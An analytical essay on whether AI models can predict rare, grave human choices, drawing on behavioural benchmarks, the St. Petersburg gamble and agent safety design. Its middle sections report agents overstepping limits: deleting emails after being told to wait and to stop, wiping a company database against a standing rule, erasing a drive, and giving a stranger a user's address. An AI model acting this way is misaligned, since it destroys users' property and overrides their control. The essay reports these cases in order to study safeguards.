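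*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and a personality questionnaire. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall. General-purpose models predicted the average answer more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ from one another. The specialised models produced realistic variety but predicted individuals less accurately. For grave decisions, a model that predicts the average accurately could still miss the few people who choose differently, as the random forest missed everyone who stayed behind in the Kincade fire.

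*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a model meant to fix both weaknesses. Chiron learned from about 268,000 records of real and simulated people, including simulated participants whose answers matched published experimental results. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, it predicted 50.4% of individual answers correctly, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models.

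The improvement was much larger for experiments. Ye and colleagues tested how well models predicted the size of treatment effects in 15 experiments that Chiron had not trained on. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. On 25 effects, Chiron's average error was 0.22, while the general-purpose models were off by between 1.25 and 3.9.

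Part of the explanation is that simulated people are too alike. Suppose a warning lowers people's willingness to accept a treatment by 1 point on a rating scale, and the standard deviation is 2 points. Cohen's d is then 0.5. If a language model predicts the 1-point change perfectly but produces simulated patients with a standard deviation of only 0.5, d comes out as 2. A hospital that used such simulations to word a consent form would greatly overestimate the wording's effect.

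Chiron is a real advance on these tests, but most of the 1.4 million "behavioural decisions" that Ye and colleagues count are answers to questions. In one example, people say how justifiable it is to cheat on taxes. In another, the model has to identify someone's mental-health condition from their tweets, which isn't a decision. Chiron also predicted answers to four questionnaires that it had not trained on for prediction, but these measured personality and vocational interests, as several of its training questionnaires did. Its experiments are based on written scenarios, and none of this evidence tests whether Chiron can predict what someone does when the consequences are real.

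### Human-looking answers to a famous gamble

The St. Petersburg paradox, versions of which appear in CPC18, shows how a model can match people on one question and then diverge from them on the next. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. They win $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the average payoff, because the prize doubles whenever its probability halves:

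½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The average is infinite, but people will pay only a few dollars to play.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models for the most they would pay. With a typical amount of randomness in the answers, 26 of them gave a finite sum and the median was $10, which looks very similar to how people answer.

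The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers the average payoff from infinity to $21. The shorter game is strictly worse for the player because it only removes the largest prizes, so a person should offer the same amount as before or less. But the offers from 26 of the 28 models now tracked the $21 average, so most of these models appeared to offer more for the shorter game than for the original.

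The models also reacted strangely to being told how much money the player had. Huang, Chen and colleagues expected a human-like bid to be somewhat higher for a player with $10,000 than for one with $100, because people with more money can afford to risk more. Only 5 of the 28 models showed this pattern, while 13 tended to bid close to everything the player had. Telling the models to imagine being human moved 23 of 112 response patterns towards what the researchers expected of people, but left 73 unchanged.

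An important limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that Huang, Chen and colleagues did not test the new versions on people. They judged the models against patterns from earlier research instead. A person good at arithmetic might also work out that the shorter game is worth $21 and offer close to that. The models' mistake is easier to see by comparing the two games than by looking at either one alone.

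Sun and colleagues found a similar mismatch in shopping choices, also without a matching human experiment. The theory predicts that weight on quality will rise and weight on price will fall. Only 26% of the model-prompt combinations showed both changes, and 12% showed the reverse of both.

The table lists what the people behind the human evidence in these four works had at stake.

| Work | Human evidence | Consequences for the people |
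|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Questionnaires, personal writing, written scenarios | None that depended on the answers |
| *BehaviorBench* | Personality questionnaire, economic games | None for the questionnaire, winnings at most in the games |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | Patterns from earlier research on gambles | No new participants |
| Sun and colleagues | Patterns from earlier research on shopping | No new participants |

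### The argument from training text

A defender of language models could reply that this testing misses their main advantage, which is the text they were trained on. It includes many memoirs, court judgments, medical case reports and forum posts in which people explain why they left a marriage, refused chemotherapy or turned off a parent's ventilator. On this view, the scarcity of grave decisions in benchmarks limits what researchers can measure, but not what the models have learned.

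Language models may predict people partly by knowing a lot about them. On SimBench, the eight models' scores correlated more closely with general knowledge than with skill in competition mathematics (r = 0.94 against 0.48). Sun and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in Nature, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. Ye and colleagues add that such predictions often get the direction of an effect right but exaggerate its size. A language model can at least attempt a question about chemotherapy by drawing on what patients have written, whereas a purely statistical model fitted to gambles cannot.

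People are more likely to write about some decisions than others. Suppose 10% of those who consider leaving a religious community actually leave, and that those who leave are nine times as likely to write about it as those who stay. The two groups will then write equally many accounts, because 0.10 × 9 equals 0.90 × 1. A reader who took the accounts at face value would expect half of the people who consider leaving to do so. A language model may also have been trained on surveys that report the true figure, and could in principle correct for the difference. But for many grave decisions, nobody has counted the people who considered acting and didn't.

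The accounts also come from people who know how things turned out. A widow who explains why she agreed to stop treatment may have forgotten the week when she nearly refused, or may leave it out. To predict her decision, a model needs information about what she believed and wanted before she made it.

Even if a model has learned the right information, its training as an assistant may keep it from using that information in its answers. On SimBench, even the best models often predicted people's answers to questions about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies less accurately than a baseline that divides responses equally among the options. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to be acceptable makes it harder for them to simulate unacceptable views. Many grave decisions involve shame or break a social norm, so a model might predict what people ought to do when many of them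 do something else.

The models reproduced the well-known human response to the original St. Petersburg gamble, but most did not adapt it sensibly when the rules changed. Scholars have discussed the gamble for three centuries, so probably few others are better covered in the training text. A family in an intensive care unit broadly resembles thousands of published cases but differs from each in its details. If the models' knowledge of those cases is similarly limited, they may predict what families typically do but miss how a particular family's circumstances change its decision.

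Fiction provides an easier test. *OdysSim* (2026) reports scores as high as 92 out of 100 for 2026 models on Lifechoices, a benchmark about decisions made by characters in novels. Characters in novels face life-changing decisions, so this is some evidence that models can predict a grave choice from a person's history. However, a model's training data may have included the novel or a summary of it. Novelists also try to make their characters' decisions intelligible, which may make them easier to predict than the decisions of real people.

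A convincing test would use real decisions that people made after the model's training data ended. Researchers would record what each person knew and wanted, along with the model's prediction, before the person decided. They would have to include people who decided to do nothing, and compare the model's predictions with a guess that everyone makes the most common choice, a simple statistical model, and each person's own forecast. With 400 patients, of whom 80% accept a treatment, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, so a model that was right 88% of the time would clearly beat guessing that everyone accepts.

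The wildfire study partly addresses this, since the decisions were real and dangerous and FLARE did transfer from one fire to another. But GPT-4o, working alone with only its general knowledge and the survey answers, failed to identify most of the people who stayed, so what it had learned from text was evidently not enough. Current models are far more capable and might do much better unaided. However, the fires took place in 2019 and 2021, and any current model may have been trained on accounts of who fled, so a proper test would require a future fire.

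## Why rare, grave decisions matter for safe AI

Waiting for the next fire is a slow way to test a model, and collecting enough grave decisions for a benchmark would be slow and expensive too. The safety argument for doing it anyway has four premises:

1. AI systems now advise people on grave decisions or carry them out.
2. Much of the harm from misjudging what people want comes from those decisions.
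3. Feedback can't correct an irreversible error.
4. Current benchmarks don't test whether models get these decisions right.

If all four are true, a model could score highly, go into wide use and then do serious harm that its score gave no reason to expect. All four are plausible, but some have better evidence than others.

### Agents with access to email and money

A chatbot does harm mainly through what people do with its answers, whereas an agent can act for them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user has connected. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan. Meta has a popular rival agent called Muse.

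Most of the work AI agents do is trivial. OpenAI measures its agents partly with LifeVal, an evaluation whose tasks include booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. But an agent can make a serious mistake during a trivial job. In September, Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. According to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Muse gave a buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) notes that Muse may have relied on permission Robb had already given. If so, it stayed within its permissions and still misjudged what he wanted. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, 2026) describes internal Meta posts about other mishaps, including chats that Muse sent to people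 who were apparently not meant to see them.

People also bring grave matters to chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculates that this is 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change a lot. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the true figure would be 120,000 people a week.

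Eight American states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The states allege that the company made unfounded safety claims while its products assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged delusions (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often such harm occurs.

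So there is good evidence that people discuss grave decisions with AI systems. There is less evidence that agents carry such decisions out.

### How much of the harm comes from rare actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on what agents do. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

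If errors are equally common among reversible and irreversible actions, the irreversible ones account for more than half of the harm when an error there is on average more than

0.992/0.008 = 124

times as harmful as an error elsewhere. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. A mistake in such an email is seldom 124 times as bad as a bug that a programmer can fix in a minute, but a deleted customer database could easily be thousands of times as bad. Perrett and colleagues use nearly this comparison against right-or-wrong scoring, which could count a deleted production database and a misspelled command as one error each.

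A small fraction of actions therefore probably causes much of the harm, but nobody has measured how much. Anthropic's data also predate Muse and Dots, and almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake. The riskiest groups of actions included displaying patients' medical records and moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory, though Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones. As agents take on more work outside programming, the share of irreversible actions will probably rise.

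### Deleted files

Deletions are the best-documented grave errors by agents. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway. Yue typed several orders to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her post, in which she wrote that she ran "like I was defusing a bomb".

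The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, whose explanation Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. She says her instruction was lost in the process. Longer testing on an inbox too small to trigger compaction could not have exposed this fault.

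Two months later, an agent took nine seconds to delete the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that Cursor, the agent, was running on Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine task when it found mismatched credentials. It deleted the database to fix the problem, despite a standing rule against destructive commands without the user's approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. In November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, the law professor William Baude lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus to an agent that was supposed to renumber pages.

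These cases support the need for better choice benchmarks less than they first appear to. Yue had already told the agent what she wanted, and guessing that a car rental company wants to keep its bookings doesn't require a model of human choice. A more accurate model of how people choose between gambles would not have protected either of them. The Muse case is somewhat better evidence, because the difficulty was knowing whether a man who wanted to sell something also wanted a stranger to have his address.

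PocketOS and Baude both got their data back, Baude because Dropbox had kept a copy. Backups make deletion reversible, and keeping them is probably a simpler safeguard than predicting which files people value. But a kidney donor can't get the kidney back, and Robb can't make the buyer forget where he lives. Developers can still learn from irreversible errors and protect later users, but they need enough cases to do so, and each case harms someone.

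### The value of keeping options open

An irreversible act can be a mistake even when it looks worthwhile on average. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about building on wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

Suppose a government can build a dam worth $100 million. The valley it would flood is worth either $20 million or $160 million if left alone. Both are equally likely, and in ten years the government will know which is true. The valley is worth $90 million on average, so building now looks slightly better than preserving it. But suppose that waiting would reduce the value of the dam by only $10 million. After ten years, the government could build if the valley turned out to be worth little and preserve it otherwise. The average value of waiting, in millions of dollars, is

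½ × 90 + ½ × 160 = 125.

That is $25 million more than building now. The gain comes entirely from being able to act on what the government learns, so even a government that isn't risk averse would prefer to wait. If it could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, it would have little reason to wait.

An agent that moves a file to a recycle bin for a month uses a little storage and gives the file's owner time to object. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that in late 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity was helping a Greek photographer build a program to sort his pictures when it ran a delete command on his whole D drive, bypassing the recycle bin.

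Delay can close off options. Some stroke treatments work only in the first few hours, and a household near a wildfire may lose its only road out while deciding whether to leave. In both cases, doing nothing can be the irreversible choice, so a system that was cautious only about acting would get them wrong.

### Safety tests that already include grave cases

OpenAI already tests its models on some grave situations, using difficult conversations chosen because they are likely to produce a bad response. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated graders judged an updated GPT-5 compliant with the desired behaviour 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI has since replaced those models, but the design is sound because it includes many more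 rare cases than a sample of ordinary conversations would, and OpenAI says that the error rates don't represent average conversations.

These tests measure whether a response meets standards that OpenAI developed with clinicians, not whether a model can predict what the user wants or will do. For suicide, meeting those standards is arguably the better thing to test. The clinicians who rated the responses broadly agree on the aim, but they agreed on the same responses only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is not entirely clear-cut.

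No such standard exists for a patient deciding whether to start dialysis or a couple deciding whether to sell their home. A good adviser has to understand what these particular people care about and how much risk they will accept. The human choice benchmarks don't test for this understanding, so the fourth premise is true of them, though not of AI testing in general.

### Asking instead of predicting

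A system that doesn't know what someone wants can usually ask. Their answer is better evidence about them than a model fitted to data from strangers, and asking leaves the decision with the person who will bear its consequences. Some agents already do this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If agents can ask whenever a choice is grave, predicting grave choices may seem unnecessary.

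One reason is that the agent still has to decide when to ask. Suppose deleting a file saves $10 if the owner doesn't need it and costs $1,000 if the owner does, and asking takes $1 of the owner's time. Let p be the chance that the owner needs the file.

| Option | Average value in dollars |
|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 10(1 − p) − 1,000p |
| Ask, and delete if the owner agrees | 10(1 − p) − 1 |
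| Leave the file alone | 0 |

Asking is better than deleting when p is above 0.1% (1,000p > 1), and better than leaving the file alone when p is below 90%.

Now suppose an agent estimates that p is 0.05% when it is really 0.5%. It deletes 1,000 such files without asking, which saves $1,000 in questions. On average, five of the deletions are wrong, at a total cost of $5,000. The agent should have asked every time, even though it was 99.5% accurate and would have done well on most benchmarks.

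In general, asking is worthwhile when p, the probability that an act is wrong, is greater than c/L, where c is the cost of a question and L is the loss from a wrong act. A larger loss therefore justifies asking at a lower probability of error. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 3,000 similar deletions without an error to show that p is below 0.1%. If a wrong deletion costs $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.001%, and the evaluator needs about 300,000 error-free deletions.

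But this reply becomes less persuasive as the stakes rise. When the threshold is 0.001%, p will exceed it in nearly every real case, so the agent can ask without estimating p precisely. It still has to recognise that the loss could be large. A folder called "old notes" might contain nothing of value or a year of constitutional law lectures, and the agent has to know something about the folder's owner to tell which.

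### A rule of always asking

Developers could avoid most of these estimates with a fixed rule that an agent must ask before doing anything irreversible. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would ask about eight questions, which would cost $8 in the example. An unnecessary question wastes at most $1, while a wrong deletion costs $1,000. The rule seems well worth its cost for an agent with access to someone's savings or medical care.

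The rule works less well if people stop reading the questions. If the owner has a chance q of catching an error when asked, asking is worthwhile only when p is greater than c/(qL). If the owner catches half the errors, the threshold in the example doubles to 0.2%, and the other half of the wrong deletions go ahead with the owner's approval.

Some evidence suggests that people tire of approving actions one by one. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they are still paying attention. Anthropic reasonably regards this as a different style of supervision, but a deletion that takes nine seconds is too fast for anyone to interrupt. The Greek photographer had also switched off Antigravity's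 requests for approval, according to PiunikaWeb, though most of his work was backed up.

Somebody also has to decide which acts the rule covers. Nobody can unsend an email, so a rule that covered every irreversible act would make a personal agent ask about every reply. Exempting routine messages might have let Muse send Robb's address, because sellers routinely tell buyers where to collect things. To write a sensible exemption, a developer has to predict which messages people would want to check.

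PocketOS already had a written rule of this kind, and Yue had given her agent an even stricter one, but the agents didn't follow them. A permission system that blocks the delete command until a person approves it would be safer, because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient about a treatment, and someone who runs an agent overnight won't want it to wake them for every irreversible act. Even so, for most irreversible acts, a fixed rule is a better default than a probability estimate that nobody has checked. The rule greatly reduces the number of grave decisions a system has to predict, but the system still has to predict some of the gravest.

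### Many small errors

Small errors might matter more in total than rare catastrophes. Imagine that 10 million people have agents that each waste $1 a week on groceries their owners didn't quite want. This comes to $520 million a year, as much as 520,000 wrong deletions at $1,000 each. Most users would never notice, and no newspaper would write about it. Small errors can also accumulate within a single task. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes "chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing all 20 steps without one is

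0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

One could argue from these numbers that researchers worry about deleted databases because such losses are vivid, and that they would do more good by slightly improving ordinary predictions.

A common answer is that one person losing $9,000 is worse than 9,000 people losing $1 each. This is true if an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have, but the difference may be fairly small. For people with $10,000 each and square-root utility, the single large loss is only about 1.5 times as bad as all the small ones together. Weighting decisions by the size of their losses can favour either side, and nobody has the figures to settle it.

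More importantly, small errors are usually easier to correct. A user can return the groceries or change the agent's settings. A company with millions of transactions can detect an average overspend of $1 and fix it, but it can't do this with a kind of error that occurs only a few times a year. Some small errors do go unnoticed for a long time, though. Poor tax advice, one of the harms alleged in the state lawsuits, may go undetected until an audit.

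Small errors can also add up to a grave one. An agent that accepted extra shifts for its owner one at a time could end up determining where she works for the next ten years, much as people drift into careers on their own. Someone who judged each shift separately would miss this.

The objection is a good reason to keep measuring ordinary errors, but the benchmarks already do that. choices13k has 13,006 gambles, and one more would add almost nothing. Even someone who thinks most harm comes from small errors could agree that the next thousand items should be about something else.

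### Choices that people would not endorse

Even perfect predictions of human choices could be a bad guide to what an AI system should do. Suppose a man in a suicidal crisis asks a chatbot for help with a plan, and the model correctly predicts that he will go through with it if he gets the help. A benchmark would count the prediction as correct, but it would be a terrible reason to help him. Pressure can also distort less extreme choices, as when people sell their shares in a panic or agree to an operation because their family is in the room. On this view, AI systems should aim at what people would endorse on reflection. Better predictions of what people do under pressure could be dangerous, because a company that knew when its customers were about to panic could choose that moment to sell them something.

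This objection is right about how systems should act, and it affects how they should be trained. A developer who rewarded a model for matching recorded choices, and then used it to decide what to do for people, would be treating choices made in panic as preferences. OpenAI trains its models to direct people in crisis to professional help, whether or not they ask for it.

But a system needs to predict what people do under pressure to be able to protect them from it. To respond well to the man in crisis, the chatbot first has to recognise that he is in danger, which is difficult because such messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would be wrong about 95% of the messages it flagged. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people. That is sensible when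 a false alarm only shows someone an unnecessary helpline number, but it would be much less sensible if false alarms locked people out of their bank accounts.

Finding out what people would endorse is also an empirical problem, and arguably a harder one. Researchers would need to record what people chose under pressure and what they later thought of their choices, and the benchmark gambles provide neither. For transformative choices, a person's earlier and later views may conflict even when both are sincere.

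The idea of endorsement can also become an excuse to override people. A frightened patient who refuses chemotherapy might refuse it just as firmly when calm. If a hospital's system discounted her refusal because she was frightened, it could help push her into an irreversible treatment she never wanted.

A short delay can sometimes avoid the choice between what a person wants now and what they would endorse later. If a client tries to sell his entire pension fund during a market crash, his adviser's software could hold the order overnight and ask him to confirm it in the morning. But if prices fall another 10% before he confirms, he loses money because the software didn't act on his first instruction.
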